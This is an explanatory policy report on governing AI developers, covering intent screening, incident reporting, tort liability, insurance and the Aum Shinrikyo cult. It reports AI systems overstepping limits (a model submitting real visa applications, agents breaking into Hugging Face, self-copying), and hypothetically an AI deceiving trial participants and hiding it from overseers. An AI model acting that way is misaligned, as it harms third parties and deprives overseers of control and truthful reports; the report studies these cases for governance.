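If the test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent developers, the share of flags that were correct would rise to about 45%. The regulator could also require flags from two separate tests. If both had the same error rates as the original and made their mistakes independently, 56% of double flags would be correct, but the chance of missing the malicious developer would rise from 20% to 36%. In practice, the tests would probably share many mistakes, because whatever made an innocent lab look suspicious on the first test would do so again on the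 second.

The consequences of a flag matter as much as its accuracy. An 80% chance of finding someone who was planning mass murder would easily justify making ten innocent labs each spend a week answering an inspector's questions. But no developer should lose its licence, let alone go to prison, because of a flag that is wrong 93% of the time.

Relaxing the rules for cleared developers also has risks. A cleared developer has about a 1 in 950 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 200 before the test. Suppose that lighter rules save each cleared developer $5 million but raise a malicious developer's chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point. The total saving is about $945 million, while the added expected harm is 20% × 1% × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. This excludes harm from careless developers, whom even a perfect test for malice would clear.

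The test would probably also become less accurate once developers could gain from passing it. Lighter rules would save them money and anyone can claim good intentions, so every developer would, including the reckless and malicious ones. The regulator could respond by offering lighter rules only to developers who open their training runs to inspectors, which someone planning an attack would find much harder to accept than an ordinary lab would. This might work, but the regulator would then be rewarding openness, and it could offer the same terms to everyone without asking about intent.

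### Where one set of rules falls short

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on reports, audits and published safety plans. These tools depend on information from the developer, and a malicious developer will withhold it or lie. A law that relied only on these tools would therefore do little to stop the most dangerous developers.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists different measures for intentional and unintentional harm. The measures for intentional harm include customer checks, detecting and disrupting malicious uses, and stronger security. For unintentional harm, it lists better accountability and analysis of why incidents happened. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct that AI makes possible.

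Some malicious developers would never deal with a regulator. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo announcement by Matias and Zhang (2026), describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. The researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone who modified such a model for a real attack would have no reason to file a safety plan.

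But a rule that applies to everyone doesn't have to rely on everyone's honesty. Bengio and colleagues want governments to monitor the use of supercomputers. Data-centre owners, most of whom wouldn't want to help a terrorist, could report large unregistered training runs. A duty to register would also give prosecutors a simple offence to charge, because it is much easier to prove that someone trained a large model without registering it than that they were planning a massacre. Neither measure would do much about the worm, which doesn't require a large training run.

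Rules designed to stop enemies have the opposite problem of burdening developers who mean no harm. If background checks, secrecy and constant monitoring cost each of the 200 developers $5 million, the total would be $1 billion, nearly all of it paid by innocent developers. The rules would still be worth the money if they cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. That seems plausible for labs with the most powerful models but not for a university group that trains small ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore protect low-risk academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy.

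A measure against one danger can increase another. François and colleagues argue that openness about AI models can improve safety because it lets outsiders examine them. That could help a careless developer find its mistakes, but an open model is also available to people who want to misuse it.

Martin finds similar conflicts among misuse threats alone, many of which need "seemingly contradictory approaches". The main example is surveillance. Martin thinks more surveillance is necessary to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, but surveillance powers can also spread beyond their original purpose and help a totalitarian state entrench itself. Martin rates stable totalitarianism as less plausible than an AI-driven war, using scores based on intuition.

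A single set of rules will struggle to guard against terrorists and overreaching governments at the same time. A separate category for deliberate harm doesn't solve this problem either, because both threats are deliberate. Lawmakers would have to consider each threat separately. They might, for example, pair new powers to monitor computing with court warrants and an expiry date.

Another objection is that punishing both groups equally would be unfair, because people who intend harm deserve more blame than people who cause it through inattention, and punishment should match blame. The Model Penal Code's ranking of mental states reflects the same idea. This is a good argument about punishment, but it doesn't apply to duties that come before any harm. Everyone has to pass a driving test, for example, and that requirement doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. The argument is also weaker for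 damages, since the victims' loss is the same whatever the developer intended.

### Candour and incident reports

Developers are often the first to learn how their AI systems fail, and other labs can avoid the same failures only if they hear about them. A developer that expects to be punished for an honest report has a reason not to make one, so rules that treat every developer as a suspect could make accidents more likely.

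*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, by Hoefer (2026), describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

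In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

Even a serious incident may not trigger a duty to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Matias and Zhang add that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered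 or disclosed before. Companies that mean no harm can evidently fail to report incidents, sometimes because they haven't looked for them.

The US government has sent mixed signals about what happens to companies that come forward. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. By mid-November, task force officials were recommending that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

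Liability might affect whether labs report incidents. Suppose a lab has had a near miss that no outsider knows about. If it reports the incident, it has a 30% chance of a $100 million penalty, for an expected cost of $30 million. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being found out and facing a $200 million penalty, for an expected cost of $20 million, so it keeps quiet. The government could change that by halving the penalty for labs that report, which would cut the expected cost of reporting to $15 million, or by doubling the penalty for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $40 million.

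California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead other labs to disclose more about their incidents, or less. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. Other labs might conclude that withholding details leads to a lawsuit, or that admitting to incidents gives the state material for one. A single case can't show which effect is stronger.

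Grading penalties by intent can also discourage candour. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and an incident report is written evidence of awareness. If a lab investigates a near miss, records the cause and later has a similar accident, its report helps to prove recklessness, while a lab that never investigated might be guilty only of negligence, a less serious charge. The report would matter less under strict liability, because nobody would have to prove what the lab knew. Concern for candour is therefore an argument against some intent-based penalties as well as against treating every developer as an enemy.

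Aviation offers a possible solution. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU Regulation No 376/2014 as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them. The regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and requires a "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Aviation thus has a common duty to report, but whether someone is punished depends partly on their state of mind.

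*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems after their release, describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring two principles from aviation into the EU's AI Act: separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Aviation also keeps airlines, regulators and investigators institutionally separate. According to the paper, without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

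AI companies may be less willing to share information than airlines. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, under which worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting, and AI labs also have trade secrets to protect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when those who report share an interest in the results, or when the law offers incentives such as a safe harbour (protection from some penalties). GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, along with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of serious ones.

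A reckless lab could abuse a safe harbour by reporting its misconduct to gain immunity. One safeguard would be to bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them prosecute the conduct using whatever they found independently. Late or false reports would get no protection. A malicious developer would still have little reason to come forward, because a report would probably end its project.

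### Common duties and graded penalties

A compromise would give every developer of a sufficiently capable system the same duties before any harm occurs, then grade punishments by mental state, as criminal law does. Bengio and colleagues propose much of the first part. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system will not cross certain red lines. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, outside auditors would have extensive access from the start of development, and governments would be ready to license or halt the most dangerous projects.

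| Stage | Rule | Does the developer's mental state matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training or release | Safety case, outside audit and security against theft | No |
| After a near miss | Prompt report and independent investigation | Only for the safe harbour, which covers honest mistakes |
| After harm or a serious breach of duty | Fines for negligence, prison for recklessness, and the longest sentences for purpose | Yes |

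Under this design, a lab that forgot to run its safety tests couldn't release its model, because it would have no safety case. The same requirement would stop a lab that wanted to skip the tests to beat a rival, and because the rival would also have to meet it, both would be under less pressure to rush. A would-be mass murderer would have to hide the project or submit a false safety case, and prosecutors could prove either offence without proving the murder plot.

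The regulator wouldn't have to guess anyone's aims in advance. Developers couldn't claim a lenient track, and a change of owner wouldn't change the rules. A court would consider intent only when it had evidence about a particular developer, which avoids most of the problem with screening all 200. Willful indifference would count as recklessness, and people who meant no harm wouldn't face the same punishment as people who did.

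The design would still do little about malicious developers who can hide. Stopping them would take police work and limits on access to dangerous materials, in addition to the common duties. Courts might not survive a catastrophe to impose penalties, so the graded penalties also have to cover breaches of the duties that apply beforehand. A developer that knowingly submitted a false safety case, for example, would face prison even if its system had not yet hurt anyone.

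Proving recklessness or negligence could be hard too. Krook points out that AI agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict, so a developer can argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The developer might also defend itself by showing that it followed industry standards. Under the *Bolam* case in English law, a professional isn't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. If the whole industry took too little care, this defence could protect the labs that helped set the standard. However, Krook sees standards emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which would give courts a baseline.

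A developer might also argue that someone else's action broke the chain of events between its conduct and the harm. Krook would allow this defence only where a user had bypassed the safeguards by sophisticated means, so a lab with weak safeguards couldn't rely on it. Krook is also wary of developers who claim to predict the benefits of their systems accurately but say the harms are impossible to foresee.

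Bengio and colleagues suggest dealing with the problem of foreseeability by holding developers legally accountable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This includes harm that foreseeably results from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict. A lab could then be liable for releasing such a system even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident.

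## Liability and insurance for harm nobody intended

US law can already make developers pay for some harm they should have foreseen and prevented, mainly through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. The threat of a lawsuit can influence only developers who would rather avoid harm and have something to lose, and its effect on them depends heavily on what a victim has to prove.

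### What a victim has to prove

The general rule is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. Suppose that a hospital loses equipment and sues the lab. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains what the hospital would have to show:

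- **Duty:** the lab owed the hospital a duty of care. Courts usually accept this, because everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others.
- **Breach:** the lab took less care than a reasonably prudent developer would have.
- **Causation:** the damage would not have happened otherwise, and it was not too remote or unforeseeable.
- **Injury:** someone suffered actual harm, normally to their body or property. Courts often reject claims for lost profits alone.

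Breach may be the hardest of these to prove, because most of the evidence is inside the lab. The standard is objective, so a hobbyist can't plead ignorance of a common safety technique. Following industry practice is no excuse either if the whole industry is careless. But Choi notes that courts wouldn't expect a developer to use cutting-edge research. That leaves a large gap in liability for AI harm, because the established safety methods may not be good enough.

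Courts also tend to define breach narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a lab to the driver of a large car that hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would probably ask whether a lab ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil thinks a lab that ran those tests would probably escape liability for a scam carried out with a jailbroken model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

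The injury requirement is a problem for preventing catastrophes. If the worm had stayed in the test environment by luck, the lab would have been just as careless, but nobody could have sued it for negligence.

Strict liability removes the need to prove breach. The hospital would still have to prove causation and injury, and persuade the court that developing such a model is "abnormally dangerous", like blasting with dynamite. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is possible, since few companies develop such models and the risks could be unusually large, but they note that courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. Legislators could impose strict liability instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

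Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, because following best practice doesn't shield them from liability. Choi cautions that this works only if developers can find cost-effective ways to prevent the harm. If they can't, strict liability just makes development more expensive, although people who think AI isn't ready for release might welcome that.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a careful lab's model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in expected harm, and the lab could collect $2 billion of the benefits. Society would gain $7 billion from its release. Under strict liability the lab would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would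 withhold it, while under negligence it would pay nothing and release it. But if the expected harm were $12 billion, the release would cost society $2 billion, and negligence would still allow it. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the wider benefits separately, through grants or tax credits.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to help victims who can't see what happened inside a lab. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, such as breaking into a bank account, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide that the lab had been careful.

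### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. None of these requires intent. The first two depend on how careful the developer was, and the last is a form of strict liability. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from some incidents, which would help victims in much the same way as Ramakrishnan's doctrine.

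Product liability suits a faulty chatbot better than the escaped worm, which did its damage before the lab had sold anything. Ramakrishnan lists models used inside the developer's own company as one of the gaps in product liability law. The bill gained more cosponsors in March 2026, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters for catastrophes because most victims would have no contract with the developer. A discussion draft precedes a formal bill, so the Act's standard of fault could still change. Senators Josh Hawley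 and Chris Murphy have proposed criminal as well as civil liability for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers that publish safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid paying for the most serious harms.

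Such protection might be worth offering in return for strict precautions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity can encourage companies to accept audits and be open about their practices. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it also removes much of the incentive to do more than the rules require. Publishing a report seems too little to ask of a company in return for immunity from a billion-dollar claim.

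### Weil's proposal: charging for near misses

Negligence and strict liability both struggle with a catastrophe so large that the developer can't pay or the courts no longer function. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases:

1. An AI system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the victims sue.
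2. The court finds that the harm could easily have been much worse. It estimates the chance that deploying the system would have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, and how much damage that would have done.
3. The court multiplies the two numbers and adds the result to the victims' ordinary damages.
4. Other developers expect the same treatment, so they take more care before deploying their own systems.

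In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, at $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 injured participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages.

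If only one in 20 deployments with this level of risk led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $40 billion rather than $2 billion to make developers bear the full risk.

The proposal therefore depends on how many near misses there are for every catastrophe. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that if there are 10, punitive damages probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks.

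The earlier example of a lab with $100 billion in assets shows why. As before, each $1 billion of safety spending halves its 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Suppose it would pay nothing after a catastrophe, every near miss leads to a successful lawsuit, and safety spending reduces near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion. Ignoring ordinary damages, the results are:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed for each near miss | Most the lab can pay | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
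|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20 billion | $100 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.14% |
| 10 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.14% |
| 5 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.29% |
| 2 | $500 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.72% |
| 1 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Nothing | 1% |

If there are at least ten near misses per catastrophe, the lab spends the ideal amount. The incidents of 2026 suggest that small failures are fairly common, but nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. The assumption about safety spending may also be wrong. Weil accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little to prevent the largest ones. A lab could then spend its money suppressing minor failures, which would leave the risk of catastrophe in place and remove the warnings those failures provide.

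Current law is another obstacle, because US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could seldom prove in AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil would extend punitive damages to ordinary negligence and strict liability, because their purpose here is to make developers pay for risk, whatever their state of mind. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026) still calls for changes to the law.

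Estimating the 0.2% would be difficult too. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, since regulators have to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong. But a regulator can require a safety test without putting a number on the risk, while a jury would have to choose between, say, 0.2% and 0.02%, a difference of $1.8 billion in damages.

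### When insurers make developers safer

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't get affordable cover, or enough capital to do without it, couldn't deploy its system. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) likewise recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Trout sorts accidents by size and by whether the victims are customers:

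| | Customers suffer the harm | Third parties suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's core systems | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

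Trout finds the greatest scope for insurers in rare disasters that harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Developers already have a commercial reason not to hurt their customers, who can buy from someone else, but strangers have no such influence. People are also more likely to misjudge rare disasters than losses they see every month.

Trout argues that AI companies are racing for market share, that their founders tend to be overconfident, and that each company would rather let its rivals pay for safety research. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from safety research whichever of them used it. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, designed to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders). Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention.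 Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its owner.

The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Trout cites research on environmental damage which found that firms took less care when they couldn't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes, but they can learn from a huge number of accidents, whereas nobody has yet had to pay for an AI catastrophe. Insurers in other markets have underpriced their policies to attract customers, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from compulsory insurance, although it didn't fund Trout's research.

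Deliberate attacks fall outside the scheme because people can't buy insurance for harm they plan to cause. As Trout puts it, "Insurers will never replace the police." But if someone else uses a careless lab's model for an attack, the lab could in principle insure against liability for failing to prevent it, because the lab didn't intend the attack.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power already has compulsory insurance for catastrophes. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty mainly among European countries, a company that runs a nuclear plant is liable for accidents at it regardless of fault, and victims can't sue the company's suppliers. The company must carry insurance up to a set limit, and a companion treaty adds public money. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also requires insurance and caps liability. Coverage is now about $16 billion per accident, most of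 which the operators of other plants would pay after the event. The public effectively bears the risk of damage above the cap.

AI lawsuits would be simpler if all claims were directed to one company. Eastland reports that it is still unsettled whether developers or users are responsible when an agent causes harm. Trout finds that insurers work best when liability falls on a single party or doesn't depend on fault. The AI LEAD Act would move slightly toward putting liability on a single party. Under the Act, a company using an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

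The Paris Convention also deals neatly with intent. If a saboteur causes an accident, the victims still claim from the company that runs the plant, which can then sue the saboteur. The victims don't have to prove anyone's state of mind, but the person who meant to do harm can still end up with the bill. (The treaty makes an exception for war and insurrection, when the company isn't liable.)

The nuclear model is a weak way to prevent AI catastrophes, though. If a law capped the $100 billion lab's liability at $16 billion, a 1% chance of a catastrophe would cost the lab or its insurer $160 million on average. Spending $1 billion to halve that chance would save them only $80 million, so neither would have a financial reason to do it.

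Weil argues that a liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for reducing catastrophic risk. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and regulators can require it, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Nuclear operators have also faced strict safety rules alongside liability for decades, so we can't tell from the industry's good safety record what insurance would have achieved alone.

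### The case for regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues regard tort law as useful but secondary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Some victims would never discover that AI was involved, for example when a criminal used a model to steal their bank password. Lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no new law. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair.

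Liability also relies on each company's view of the danger. If several labs are equally risky but disagree about how risky they are, the one that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to release its model. A rule requiring them all to run the same tests would not depend on their opinions.

Weil answers some of this. A statute could settle the rules in advance, and developers would respond to expected liability long before any court awarded damages. An insurer would provide a second assessment of the risk. Like Shavell, Weil also points out that regulators often know less than firms do.

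Liability could also discourage labs from investigating and disclosing new risks. This problem is harder because society depends heavily on the labs to do both. "Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance" (2024) suggested that legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to investigate risks, or by using strict liability in some cases. By 2026 Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper, had concluded that no change to the liability rules would be enough.

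Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the model caused the harm, and the best evidence may be the lab's own records, which gives the lab a reason not to keep them. The punitive damages Weil proposes could strengthen that incentive, since a lab that had estimated a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would have supplied the number used to calculate a $2 billion award against it.

Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce these risks. Such checks would supplement liability and also make it work better. If the law required every lab to test for dangerous capabilities and give the results to a regulator, a lab could no longer avoid liability by staying ignorant. Courts would have better evidence, and insurers could set more accurate prices.

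### From careless to reckless to malicious

Liability and insurance work differently on each kind of developer:

| Instrument | Careless | Reckless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Encourages the usual precautions | Ignored warnings help victims prove their case, but the developer may still expect to profit | Little deterrence, though victims can claim any remaining assets |
| Strict liability | Encourages new precautions as well | Victims don't need to prove what the developer knew | Little deterrence, as with negligence |
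| Punitive damages for near misses | Requires a change in the law | Possible now, but probably not on the scale Weil wants | May bankrupt a group whose first attack does limited damage |
| Compulsory insurance | Makes risky conduct more expensive | Works if the insurer discovers the risk and raises the price or refuses cover | No cover for the attack, and little reason to apply |

Liability can still deter a reckless developer, but only if the damages it expects to pay exceed what it hopes to gain. Suppose a lab expects to earn $4 billion by releasing a model before a rival, and knows that the release adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe for which it would have to pay everything it has, $100 billion. The lab releases the model because its expected loss is only $1 billion.

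Trout notes that insurers can refuse to pay when a customer has been grossly negligent. This gives labs a reason to be careful, but it could leave victims with nothing. If the insurer pays regardless, a reckless lab has less reason to be careful. The law could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the lab, much as the Paris Convention lets a nuclear company sue a saboteur.

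Damages can disable a malicious organisation even if they don't deter it. In 1987 an Alabama jury ordered the United Klans of America, a white supremacist group, to pay $7 million over the murder of Michael Donald, a Black teenager. The group had to give its headquarters to Donald's mother. This works only when the organisation has assets to seize and the courts can act before it does something worse.

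Liability may do more against malicious people who need a careless developer's model. If the developer would have to pay for an attack that better security could have prevented, it has a reason to protect its models from theft and watch for misuse. These precautions can't stop a malicious developer that trains its own model.

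## What is known about people who have sought mass harm

There is no documented case of anyone training an advanced AI model in order to kill large numbers of people. The best evidence about how such a developer might behave comes from people who tried to cause mass death by other means.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The closest historical match is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces its growth from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain biological weapons.

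Few violent groups have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), Aum had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, and it recruited scientists in Japan, Russia and elsewhere. It did not want to kill everyone, because it hoped to emerge from the war it expected as the supreme power in Japan.

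Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed cult members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a detailed study of the cult's weapons programmes. As Bleek summarises the findings, the cult sprayed its products around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody, not even the members who accidentally breathed them in. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and the group tended to neglect technical problems. Asahara, the cult's leader, eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A capable AI adviser might make up for some of that missing experience, so Aum's failures are only limited reassurance.

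The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA). ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995 sickened more than 6,000 people, and that its fourteenth victim died in 2020.

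Police already had strong grounds to investigate. Cult members had killed a disillusioned follower, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. When neighbours complained in 1993 about foul-smelling material raining down near a cult building, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by Takashi Kakimi, the senior official who oversaw the investigation, describes how police investigated Aum before the attack. In the summer of 1994 they learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On November 16 a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near an Aum site, but police did not raid Aum for another four months. Officials worried about their officers' safety, and the Tokyo force, which had elite investigators,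 had no jurisdiction until Aum abducted a man in Tokyo in February 1995. Police then set the raid for March 22, on a warrant for the abduction and the man's death. Aum attacked the subway two days before that date, apparently to create a diversion. Six Aum followers served in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned the cult about the raid.

Aum's leaders were willing to kill thousands of people, but they still feared the police. After officers arrested three of them for land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. It also avoided buying bacteria from legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchases. Fear of arrest therefore delayed the programme by more than a year and probably left the cult with worse materials. But it didn't make the cult give up, and in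 1995 the prospect of a raid seems to have triggered the subway attack. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports that Japan executed Asahara and 12 other senior members in 2018, 23 years after the attack.

### Aims and abilities

Aum wanted a war that it would survive, but other groups have had different aims. Torres sorts the agents who might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe into five types: superintelligent AI, people with idiosyncratic motives (such as some school shooters), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Most states and political terrorists don't fit this description because they want to rule or change the world. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. For example, 39 members of Heaven's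 Gate, an American cult, killed themselves in 1997 but didn't try to kill anyone else.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, classifies such people by their goals instead:

- killing a large part of humanity
- destroying civilisation
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

A group's goal affects what kind of AI it would want. A group that expects to rule the survivors has a good reason not to build an AI it can't control, whereas a group that wants extinction might not mind building one. Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the powerful institutions that create much of the danger without wanting a catastrophe. Torres recommends studying both these institutions and the people who seek mass harm.

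*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, Cambridge University Press, 2023) asks whether terrorists could destroy humanity and describes three pathways. In an existential attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves, perhaps with an engineered pathogen, or trick states into a nuclear war. In a spoiler attack, they sabotage something that protects humanity from another danger, such as the safeguards on a superintelligent AI. Terrorists can contribute to the third pathway, systemic harm, without wanting to end the world. For example, an ordinary terrorist attack might lead a government to remove the safeguards from a powerful AI in its hurry to hunt down the attackers, and the AI could then become the greater threat.

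A direct attack would take extraordinary skill. The other two pathways take much less, but they work only if the timing is right, for example if another catastrophe is already close. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, because terrorist groups' ambitions have far exceeded their abilities.

The record since Aum mostly supports them. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Even people with very extreme beliefs tend to use conventional weapons. In May 2025, a man who objected to people being born without their consent bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California,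 injuring four people and killing only himself.

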